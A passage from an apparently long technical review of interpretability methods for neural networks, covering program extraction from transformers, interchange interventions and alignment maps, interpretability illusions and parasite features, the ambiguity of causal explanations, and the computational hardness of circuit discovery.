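They count a program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the original network's at every position that matters. Both programs for finding the most frequent letter shrank to three lines. The first line computes each letter's share of all tokens so far, and the other two choose the letter with the largest share.

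### A recovered program for brackets

A more interesting program came from a network that had learned strings of correctly nested brackets, at most four deep. After each symbol, the network has to say which symbols could come next. With the variable names changed, the recovered program is:

```
shares  = aggregate(token)
scores  = elementwise(shares)
allowed = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line has no "select", so each position gives equal weight to every token so far. After "(()", the tokens are a start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, with shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The start marker appears exactly once, so its share is the share of a single token. The opening share exceeds the closing share by that same 1/4, so one bracket is still open.

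The second line applies three rules to these shares. Another opening bracket is allowed if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket is allowed if at least one is open, and the string may end if none are open. The last line turns the scores into yes-or-no answers. In this example, both kinds of bracket are allowed but the string can't end yet.

No function in the library matched the second line, which is the most important in the recovered program, so that line is still a small neural network. The program runs without human help, but Huang and colleagues had to work out the line's three rules by looking at the network's outputs for sample inputs.

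### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. For each task, they chose the network that did best on long strings and counted it as generalising if it was right on at least 90% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens.

| Type of task | Tasks | Networks that generalised | Networks that yielded a faithful program |
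|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the six networks that failed to generalise yielded a program. The tasks for three of them were copying strings with repeated symbols, telling whether the number of ones was even, and adding binary numbers. The addition network got only half of the short sums right, so it had probably not learned a general algorithm.

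Most of the recovered programs have fewer than ten lines, though some describe very little computation. The program for one language, which consists only of strings of ones, is a single line that always gives the same answer. Two other programs use only the current token. The programs for sorting, copying and counting are better evidence that trained networks can contain recognisable algorithms.

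The results support an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a task has a short RASP program. The conjecture is intuitive because a RASP program applies the same rules at any length, whereas there is no reason to expect a network that has learned a collection of special cases to work beyond the lengths it was trained on.

But part of the connection comes from how Huang and colleagues ran the test. A program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which networks that didn't generalise made mistakes. Those mistakes may follow no simple rule even if the network handles short inputs in a simple way. When the researchers required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of six networks that didn't generalise could be simplified. The other three could not, even though they were almost always right at those lengths, so the test doesn't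 explain the whole connection.

Training ten networks per task from different random starting weights also produced exceptions. All ten networks that copied strings with unique pairs of neighbouring symbols generalised, but only seven yielded programs. For another task, two networks yielded programs although none of the ten generalised.

The same experiment showed an advantage of programs over circuits. After pruning, ten networks that had learned to find the most frequent letter had seven different connection graphs among them, but all ten yielded the same program, because a program doesn't need to specify which attention head performs each operation.

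### The hypothesis moves into the language

Researchers using these methods must choose a language for the extracted program, even though they don't have to propose an algorithm. The methods can find a program only if the language can express it briefly, so the choice of language is itself a hypothesis about how the network might work.

MIPS searches for integer formulas of up to six symbols. It found the five-symbol formula for a running total modulo 3, $(a + x) \bmod 3$, but the obvious formula for the next digit in base-3 addition, $(\text{carry} + s + t) \bmod 3$, has seven. This may help explain why MIPS solved binary addition but not addition in any base from 3 to 7. MIPS also failed on a running total modulo 4, which needs only five symbols, so length wasn't the only obstacle.

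*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Discrete Transformer designed for program extraction. Each attention head learns to copy a value from a single position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. After training, the method checks whether each head reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, then searches for a formula for each MLP.

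The extracted programs gave the right answer every time on 20 of 24 integer tasks. One task was to tell whether exactly one of the last two bits was 1. MIPS expressed the rule as a logical operation, exclusive or, while the Discrete Transformer expressed it as the arithmetic formula $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which gives the same result for every pair of bits.

Zhang and colleagues also changed which parts a network could use. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally learned the formula

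$$x_{t-1} + \max(0,\, x_t - x_{t-1})$$

When the designers removed the MLPs, the network used an attention head to pick out the larger number instead. Both programs correctly describe their networks, but the designers had largely decided which algorithm the extraction would find. They also left out tasks whose rules their operations couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate doesn't show how often the language would be inadequate.

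D-RASP places fewer limits on what a program can compute, because it can translate any transformer of the right type whose layer normalisation can be replaced. Its main assumption is about which programs are short and readable. The ready-made library covered only 34% of the "select" operations in the final programs, 30% of the projections that produce outputs and 19% of the MLP functions. People had to interpret the rest from plots, which was easier because the tokens were familiar, such as numbers and brackets.

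Huang and colleagues trained a network on a formal language in which a string is valid if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0. The network was always right in their tests, but they couldn't extract a D-RASP program from it. Theorists predict that C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express the rule. A finite state machine can express it with one bit of memory, which records whether the latest symbol other than 2 was a 0. Someone who looked only at the D-RASP result might conclude that the network had learned something complicated, when its behaviour has a very simple description as a finite state machine.

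The method can also fail on rules that D-RASP can presumably express. It worked for brackets nested up to two, four or twelve deep, but not for those nested up to three deep, because the fixed scales changed that network's answers too much.

### Matching outputs and matching causes

A program can give the same outputs as a network without working in the same way. For example, early in training, one of the networks that copied strings with unique neighbouring pairs looked for matches to the current token and the previous token separately, then added the two scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable before the network looked for a match. The network was right over 99% of the time at both stages, so comparing outputs would hardly distinguish the two programs.

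| Method | What the program's outputs have to match | What the method checks inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS | The correct answers | Formulas reproduce the table of hidden states, with no interventions |
| Discrete Transformer | The correct answers | Rules and formulas fit each part's recorded behaviour, with no interventions |
| D-RASP | The network's own outputs, including mistakes | Removing or replacing parts leaves the outputs nearly unchanged |

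MIPS uses the network's internal states to construct its program, so it doesn't infer its variables from the outputs alone. But it treats $f$ as a table and never examines how the network computes the carry. Michaud and colleagues proved that the addition program is correct for all ten-digit binary numbers, using a program verifier and handwritten annotations. The proof is about the program and would hold even if the network added in some other way.

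Huang and colleagues intervene on the network by removing connections and running what remains. This shows that the remaining parts are enough to produce nearly the same outputs. It doesn't show that none of the removed parts had an effect, since the effects of two removed parts can cancel out. The method also trains new constants and sometimes new MLPs to make the outputs match, which could hide some of the damage from the removals.

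An interchange intervention would test the variables more directly. In the copying program, the stored previous tokens form one variable, and the translation already shows which attention head produces it, so researchers don't need to search for a subspace with DAS. Suppose the base list is 14, 23, 6, 9, the source list is 23, 14, 6, 9, and the network has just written 23. The next number should be 6 for the base and 14 for the source. If a researcher copies only the stored previous tokens from the source into the base, the second position will store 23 as its previous token, while its own token is still 23. If the program describes the network correctly, the network will then write 23 again, which is wrong for both lists.

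## Whether the evidence singles out one high-level model

If the copying network writes 23 in this last test, the result will support the extracted program, but a different program might also have passed. A swap counts as a success when the network gives the predicted output, but the network can give that output for reasons unrelated to how it normally works. This problem affects unsupervised methods as well as DAS, because researchers who find features or programs without a hypothesis often use interventions as their final check.

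### The subspace illusion

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (among them Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS) described how a search for subspaces can go wrong. A network with one input, $x$, and three hidden neurons is enough to show the problem:

| Neuron | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $x$ | 0 |
| $h_2$ | always 0 | 2 |
| $h_3$ | $x$ | 1 |

The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The network also stores $x$ in $h_1$, but the output does not depend on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is constant in normal use, so only $h_3$ makes the output vary.

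Suppose the base is $x = 1$ and the source is $x = 5$. The neurons hold (1, 0, 1) on the base and (5, 0, 5) on the source. Copying $h_3$ changes the output to the source's output, 5, while copying $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves it at 1. DAS can also find a direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and a swap along this direction adds half of that difference to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The three neurons now hold (3, 2, 1), so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap produces the source's output for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100% even though the network never uses it.

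Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They argued that such a direction misrepresents the network because it relies on the null space, the directions that later layers ignore.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, again including Geiger, replied in 2024. One of their arguments, as Sutter and colleagues explain in *Parasite Features*, was that a genuine representation can also lie partly in the null space. In the earlier two-neuron network, for example, the output depends only on $h_1 + h_2$, so raising one neuron and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. The direction that holds $x_1$ is 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis, and about 18% of its squared length lies in the null space. Removing that part would leave only the direction of $h_1 + h_2$, and a swap along it would copy the source's whole answer instead of $x_1$.

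Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point to another argument in the reply, that the subspaces DAS finds still let researchers predict and control a network's behaviour. The illusory direction above also lets them do this, so this ability can't show that the network uses a subspace.

The first argument is more convincing. It means that overlap with the null space doesn't prove a result is an illusion. In the three-neuron network, a better warning sign is that the swap sets $h_2$ to 2, although $h_2$ is 0 for every possible input.

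### Swaps that produce unnatural activations

Unnatural values like this are common. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call them divergent representations and give a geometric reason for them. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1, with the source at (1, 0) and the base at (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it falls outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that, given enough pairs, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

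They then measured the effect for three common methods, including Boundless DAS and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. With each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Other experiments make much larger changes. In their work on Claude, Lindsey and colleagues sometimes multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

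Whether unnatural values matter depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. If later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive or negative, changing it from 1 to 5 makes no difference. In the three-neuron network, moving $h_1$ from 1 to 3 is harmless for a similar reason, but moving $h_2$ to 2 is harmful because it activates a route to the output that no input uses. An unnatural value can also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure, so the network can pass the test but act strangely elsewhere.

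Grant and colleagues propose a loss term that penalises swaps for moving activations away from natural ones. In the price-range experiment with Alpaca, it reduced this divergence without lowering the IIA. In artificial tasks, a version of it also made the swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present it as a first step because it reduces all divergence, whether harmful or not.

### Parasite features

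False positives can occur even when activations stay natural. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues showed that a swap can produce natural activations and the predicted output while linking two things that the network keeps separate.

Their main example is the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a language model chooses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model does this, but a model may well have one direction, $g$, that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another, $n$, that controls the verb. Suppose $g$ is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model writes "is" when $n$ is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ for both.

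An alignment map can re-express these two numbers as $u = g$ and $v = n - g$. The map is linear and invertible, since $g = u$ and $n = u + v$. The researcher now treats $u$ as the hypothesised variable and copies it from "woman" to "man":

| | $u$ | $v$ | $g$ | $n$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" (base) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | is |
| "woman" (source) | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | is |
| Base after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |

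The swap changes the verb as the hypothesis predicts. A swap in the opposite direction lowers $n$ to −3, which favours "is" even more strongly, and swaps between subjects of the same gender change nothing. The values after the first swap, $g = 1$ and $n = 1$, are about what "women" would produce, so they would pass a check for unnatural activations.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting variable a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with a direction that changes the output, although the model doesn't connect the two. The subspace illusion is a special case in which the first direction has no effect on the output and the second is never active.

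Any swap of a single coordinate under a linear map has the form

$$h^{s \to b} = h^b + \big(r \cdot (h^s - h^b)\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction in which the swap reads the difference between the source and the base, and $w$ is the direction in which it writes the result. In the example, the swap reads only gender but writes to both gender and number. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction cleanly separates two groups of inputs, another steers the output, and the groups are compact enough that swaps within a group don't change the answer by accident.

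DAS normally uses a rotation, which forces $r$ and $w$ to be the same direction. This makes parasites harder to produce but does not rule them out. In the example, the most effective direction lies halfway between $g$ and $n$, and using it moves $n$ from −1 to 0, the boundary between the two verbs. If the values of $g$ were −3 and 3 instead, the same direction would move $n$ to 2 and the parasite would work.

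The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations, then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates. Because a normal model doesn't already follow the absurd rule, Sutter and colleagues measured how much a swap shifted the odds towards the predicted verb. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps at the best layer multiplied the odds by about 17, compared with 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figure was about 12 with either map, which suggests that ordinary DAS can find parasites too.

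### The carry in Llama

The problem with the implausible rule about gender can also affect a plausible hypothesis. DAS had trouble finding the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, as the MIB scores showed. Sutter and colleagues used the more flexible map and found a variable at layer 20 that seemed to be the carry. When the base and source had different carries, swapping this variable usually changed the answer by 10, as predicted.

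They then deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. If the model were getting the carry from this subspace, it should have gotten many sums wrong. Its accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unmodified model and an average of 99.1% after they deleted random subspaces of the same size.

This isn't conclusive, because later layers can sometimes compensate for a deletion, but a second test makes the result more convincing. Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to find a "carry" that changes the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. A variable that turns 91 into 84 is useless for addition, yet the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. The map could apparently connect the presence of a carry to almost any change in the answer, so its success with 10 is little evidence of how the model adds.

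The location also makes a genuine carry less likely. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model combines the two numbers at layer 18, so by layer 20 it should already have the total.

The theory's main weakness is that Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions are causally independent. They say it is enough that the two concepts are unrelated, or that moving along one direction does not change how the other affects the output. The first condition is easy to judge for gender and verb number, but not for a carry and the tens digit, which are related in arithmetic, so their independence has to be judged by tests like these.

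A plot of the two coordinates also helps distinguish genuine subject-verb agreement from the parasites. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points throughout the plane and recorded what the model did at each. For genuine agreement, singular subjects lay in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region where it writes plural ones. For both parasites, the two groups of inputs lay in a region where the intervention changed nothing.

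### Any network, any algorithm

The risk grows with the flexibility of the map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if an alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as texts can.
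- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to assign a separate neuron to each variable in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

These conditions are fairly weak. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second condition if its numbers have unlimited precision.

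Suppose a network adds two numbers without ever computing a carry. Each sum has its own activation vector, so a sufficiently flexible map can assign the vector for 27 + 64 a carry of 1, along with other coordinates that identify the sum. Swapping in the carry from 18 + 11 changes it to 0 and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. No real sum has this combination of coordinates, so the map can translate it into any unused activation vector that makes the network output 81. Doing this for every combination gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. But the map computes how the missing carry changes the answer, and the network only converts the resulting vector into "81".

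Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that similar maps can be learned in practice, using small reversible neural networks as the maps. On the pair-comparison task, they reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the right one of two names, using a variable for the order in which the names appear. The IIA was 100% in models with random weights. With flexible maps, they also found the algorithm in trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

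The 410-million-parameter model could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave an almost perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The IIA for linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and training doesn't always find it. For the high-level model that stores the identity of the first object, the IIA stayed near 50% even with a flexible map. When trained on 1,000 examples, the map could memorise them and reach an IIA of over 99% on those same examples, but it couldn't memorise 1.28 million.

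The results were more encouraging when Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that were not in the training sentences. Even a complex map could no longer align the random model, while in the trained model the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. The perfect score on the random model in the first tests, where training and test sentences could share names, had evidently depended on names the map was trained on.

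Linear maps can miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers never resolved a similar dispute over how complex probes should be, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations.

### Which alignment maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, they compare it with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation.

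They respond by separating implementing an algorithm from explaining behaviour. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map, because the map gives researchers real control over the network. But an explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on untried inputs, and a map that works like a lookup table won't help with that.

One of their examples is a circuit for the pair-comparison task. Its gate $D_1$ checks whether the first pair matches, but no other gate uses the result. Another gate, $D_2$, computes the final answer from all four inputs, and no gate checks whether the second pair matches. Because the answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal exactly when the second pair matches. A map can therefore use $D_1$ as the variable for the first pair and "$D_1$ equals $D_2$" as the variable for the second. Copying in the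 first variable's value from another input while keeping the second fixed then changes $D_2$ as the two-step algorithm predicts. The two-step algorithm therefore passes every test, even though the circuit computes the answer in one step.

A linear map of the two gates couldn't produce this result, because changing $D_1$ from 0 to 1 has to raise $D_2$ in some runs and lower it in others, and a linear map always adds the same amount for the same difference between source and base. Restricting the maps therefore excludes some bad explanations, but parasite features show that allowing only linear maps doesn't exclude all of them.

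Geiger and colleagues suggest that the right restriction on maps depends on how a system works and learns, and could differ between artificial networks and brains. One argument for linear maps is that later parts of a system can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract.

The evidence about how networks encode variables is mixed. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols, and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Swapping a linear subspace can't separate two positions that share a direction. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in large pretrained language models, but Sutter and colleagues see growing evidence for such encodings, and cite work on sentence structure and on numbers arranged in a helix.

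Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. A circle of weekdays is curved, but it lies in a two-dimensional subspace that DAS can swap as a whole. Geiger and colleagues count this as a multidimensional linear representation.

When only a non-linear map works, that may be because the researcher chose the wrong variable. The Othello network seemed to encode the board non-linearly until researchers labelled pieces "mine" and "my opponent's" instead of "black" and "white". A piece's colour is a non-linear combination of whose piece it is and whose turn it is.

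### Counting the explanations of a small network

Many explanations can fit a network even under the strictest maps. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to enumerate all, or nearly all, candidate explanations. They matched variables only to neurons or groups of neurons, with no rotations.

Their main example computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues studied it in two ways:

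| | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| What they listed | Every part of the network that might compute the answer alone | Two algorithms, from 56 that would fit |
| Test | The part gives the right answers with everything else removed | Swaps give the predicted answers (IIA of 100%) |
| What passed | 85 circuits | Both algorithms |
| Explanations found | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit | 159 ways to match the algorithms to neurons |

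The numbers are large partly because the same neuron can have several consistent interpretations. Suppose a neuron holds $a + b$, where each input is 0 or 1. The sum is above 1.5 only when both inputs are 1, and above 0.5 when at least one is, so we can read the neuron as AND or as OR depending on the threshold. Either reading can be part of an algorithm for exclusive or.

Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation by the first approach, and fewer than 2% did by the second.

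These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of the 45,543 may differ only slightly. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A network with spare neurons might also really compute the same thing in two ways at once.

Large networks may be less ambiguous, since they have much more to do. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network on several logical operations, the number of explanations fell to about four. But ambiguity remained in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers.

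None of these objections changes the main result that two different algorithms can both have perfect IIA on the same network. Wu and colleagues had already allowed for this possibility in their work on Alpaca.

Whether uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to control a network could likewise use any explanation that works. For someone who wants to know which algorithm the network follows, two incompatible answers are a problem, and simplicity may not be enough to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one should reject an explanation just because it needs one more neuron than its rival.

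### Assumptions in place of hypotheses

Learning the high-level model from data doesn't avoid the problem. The best-known result comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to recover independent factors, such as an object's size and colour, from unlabelled data. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without further assumptions.

Let $z$ be a list of at least two independent factors. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which

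$$P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \quad \text{for every } u$$

while, for almost every $z$,

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}(z) \neq 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j$$

The first line means that the new factors, $f(z)$, have the same distribution as the true ones. The second means that each new factor depends on every true factor. Any data that the true factors could have produced could equally have come from the new ones.

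For example, suppose size and colour are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. A plot of one against the other is a round cloud. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new factors are mixtures of size and colour, but they are also independent and standard normal. The cloud looks the same, so collecting more data won't show which axes are right.

An extra assumption can break the tie. If size and colour are both usually zero and affect the data linearly, the cloud becomes a cross whose arms lie along the true axes. Sparse autoencoders rely on roughly this idea. The other unsupervised methods make different assumptions:

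| Method | What helps it choose an answer | Example of when it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Few features are active at once | Two concepts always appear together |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | A variable has one value at a time, and variables lie at right angles | The subspaces for two variables overlap |
| UCAD | Every factor has anchors | Every neuron serves several factors |
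| Program extraction | The program is short in the chosen language | The real algorithm is short only in another language |

Each method therefore replaces a hypothesis about one task with an assumption about networks in general. Researchers can apply the same assumption to tasks they don't understand, but it may be false or may not be enough to determine a single answer. For example, many features still differ between sparse autoencoders that start from different random weights.

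Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies to methods that only observe data, but researchers who study networks can also intervene on them. In the three-neuron network, $h_1$ and $h_3$ always have the same value when nobody intervenes, but changing them separately shows that only $h_3$ affects the output. Interventions can rule out many alternatives that observation can't. Sometimes more than one remains, as when several of Méloux and colleagues' algorithms passed tests that used interventions.

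Parasites could also appear in unsupervised methods. Sutter and colleagues suggest that a sparse autoencoder could merge two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs and one that steers outputs, but they haven't tested this.

### Tests that could separate the candidates

No single test detects all these problems, but several together would make a false explanation much less likely.

Deleting a proposed variable shows whether the network needs it. The subspace for the carry failed this test. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in Llama passed, because the model got most ordinary sums wrong without them. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the network may have a second copy of the variable. It then helps to test whether the map can also find a variable whose effect no sensible algorithm would produce, such as a carry worth 7. If the map finds that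 variable just as easily, its success with the real hypothesis is very little evidence for that hypothesis.

New inputs can reveal a map that has memorised its training examples, as the experiment with different names did, but they may not reveal a parasite. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to connect the subject's topic to the sentiment, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. They trained it on words such as "movie" and "meal" and tested it on new ones such as "concert" and "breakfast". On the new words, swaps between the two topics still multiplied the odds of the predicted sentiment by about 37. The model can presumably distinguish food from entertainment in words the map hasn't seen, so a parasite that uses this distinction will work on them too.

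A harder test is to predict what the network does without intervention. If Llama used the variable at layer 20 as its carry, sums where that variable had the wrong value should be wrong by 10. Knowing whether a sentence is about food, however, would not help us predict the sentiment the model reports. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others (2025) showing that variables located inside a model helped predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task. An altered version of the price-range task might give the prices in Turkish lira.

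The most direct test uses networks whose algorithms are already known. Researchers can compile a program into a transformer, although the result differs from a normally trained network. They can also use interchange intervention training (Geiger et al., 2022), which swaps activations between inputs during training and adjusts the weights until chosen neurons behave like chosen variables in the algorithm. A good discovery method should find the built-in algorithm and reject others that give the same answers.

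In an even simpler thought experiment, Sutter and colleagues add one neuron to an ordinary language model. The neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything, and a method that uses it to conclude that gender controls the verb is wrong. Tests with richer algorithms would need more care, because a network built to implement one algorithm may also implement others. Before marking a method's answer as wrong, researchers would have to check that the network doesn't also implement the algorithm the method found.

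## What limits each approach on large networks

Researchers know the right algorithm in advance only for small or specially built networks. In a large language model, there are far more explanations to consider and far more places to look for each one. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), specifying an algorithm in advance makes the search practical for large language models, but researchers then can't find an algorithm they didn't specify.

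### Counting hypotheses, sites and pairs

There are 29,281 ways to connect five labelled variables with arrows that form no loops, and about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to connect ten. Many of these graphs differ only in which variable has which name, but over a trillion ten-variable graphs remain if we count such copies once. Each graph also allows many sets of rules. For example, a yes-or-no variable that depends on three other yes-or-no variables could follow any of 256 rules, because a rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight combinations of their values.

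People who test hypotheses never go through this list of graphs. Most of the graphs couldn't produce the right answers, and Wu and colleagues tested only four algorithms on Alpaca. This approach can miss the right algorithm if nobody thinks to test it.

Methods that learn the graph have to search through the possible graphs. UCAD, the method in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, gradually adjusts the probability of each link instead of trying graphs one at a time, but it may not find the best graph. For each simulated graph, Saulus and colleagues trained 60 models and kept the best, and the best settings varied from case to case.

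DAS needs a separate training run for each combination of layer, token position and subspace size. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activation vectors with 4,096 entries, so a 20-token prompt gives 32 × 20 × 4,096, or about 2.6 million, combinations. Boundless DAS learns the subspace size, which leaves 640 runs, one for each layer and position. Each run still adjusts a rotation matrix with 16.8 million entries, and doubling the network's width would quadruple that number. If a variable is spread over two of the 640 places, there are about 204,000 pairs to try.

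No one searches every layer and position in a large network. Researchers skip layers, guess the position from the prompt, or first use a quick method such as PLOT to choose a layer. These shortcuts keep the computation manageable, but researchers miss any variable in a layer they skip.

The number of runs UCAD needs to collect its intervention data grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Its only test on neural networks used 96 neurons, and overwriting each of them on 500 inputs took 48,000 runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons in its MLPs alone, so the same procedure would take about 229 million runs for a single token position. The simulations suggest that UCAD might work without these intervention data.

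The number of base and source pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. In Wu and colleagues' full definition, each of $k$ variables has its own source, so $N$ inputs produce $N^{k+1}$ combinations. The 8,100 two-digit sums produce 65 million combinations with one variable and about 530 billion with two.

This limit is the easiest to manage because IIA is an average, so it can be estimated from a random sample of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true value, however many pairs there are in total. Rare failures are harder to rule out. If all 10,000 swaps succeed, up to about 0.03% of pairs could still fail, which is almost 20,000 of the 65 million pairs of sums.

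### What the hardness results prove

Some of these searches are also NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for any one of them would also solve thousands of other notoriously difficult problems quickly. A method is "fast" if its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size instead of, say, doubling with every extra neuron. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no NP-hard problem has such a method.

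Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-hard, so Li and colleagues use an approximate search to find their buckets. This does little harm, because a bucket can still be informative even if it isn't the largest possible.

Finding the Boolean rank of a network's wiring, the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it, is also NP-hard. But if every factor has anchors, comparing the rows and columns of the wiring matrix finds the factors quickly. The hard cases are therefore ones that UCAD's uniqueness theorem excludes.

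The most extensive results are about circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse what it takes to find sets of neurons with various useful properties:

| What to find | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer alone | NP-hard | Harder still |
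| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose values, copied from another input, carry over its answer | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A working circuit with one neuron that it is known to need | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not another | Fast | Unknown |

The proof of the first result turns the clique problem into a question about circuits. Suppose we want to find three people in a town who are all friends with each other. We build a network with one neuron for each person and one for each friendship. A friendship neuron is active only if the neurons for both friends are present, and the output is 1 only if at least three friendship neurons are active. A circuit of eight neurons can output 1 only if it contains the input, the output, three people and the three friendships between them, so finding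 such a circuit means finding three mutual friends. The same construction works for groups of any size, and the search becomes hard when the group can be large. The network has only four layers, so shallow networks are not necessarily easier.

These results assume only that P ≠ NP, not the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that the problem stays hard even when the search is limited to small circuits, but this proof assumes a different conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe that conjecture but doesn't disprove it.

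### Why hard problems are sometimes manageable

An NP-hardness proof shows that no fast method works on every network, but it leaves open whether trained networks are among the difficult ones. Engineers routinely solve large cases of NP-hard problems with specialised software, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit searches into a form that this software accepts. They write that hardness should not stop interpretability research, but they also think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a structure that would make the general problem easy.

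Redundancy is one structure that could help the search. If many circuits in a network can do the same job, a search is more likely to find one of them. But those circuits may represent competing explanations, which would make the answer less certain.

Another option is to search for a circuit that meets a weaker requirement. Suppose we switch off a network's neurons one after another in a fixed order. The answer is right at the start and wrong by the end, so at some point switching off one more neuron must make it wrong. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 19 tests for the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons still on just before that point form a working circuit that needs at least one of its neurons, but all the others could be irrelevant. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular circuit searches mostly solve problems like this one,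 which would explain why the circuits they find often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

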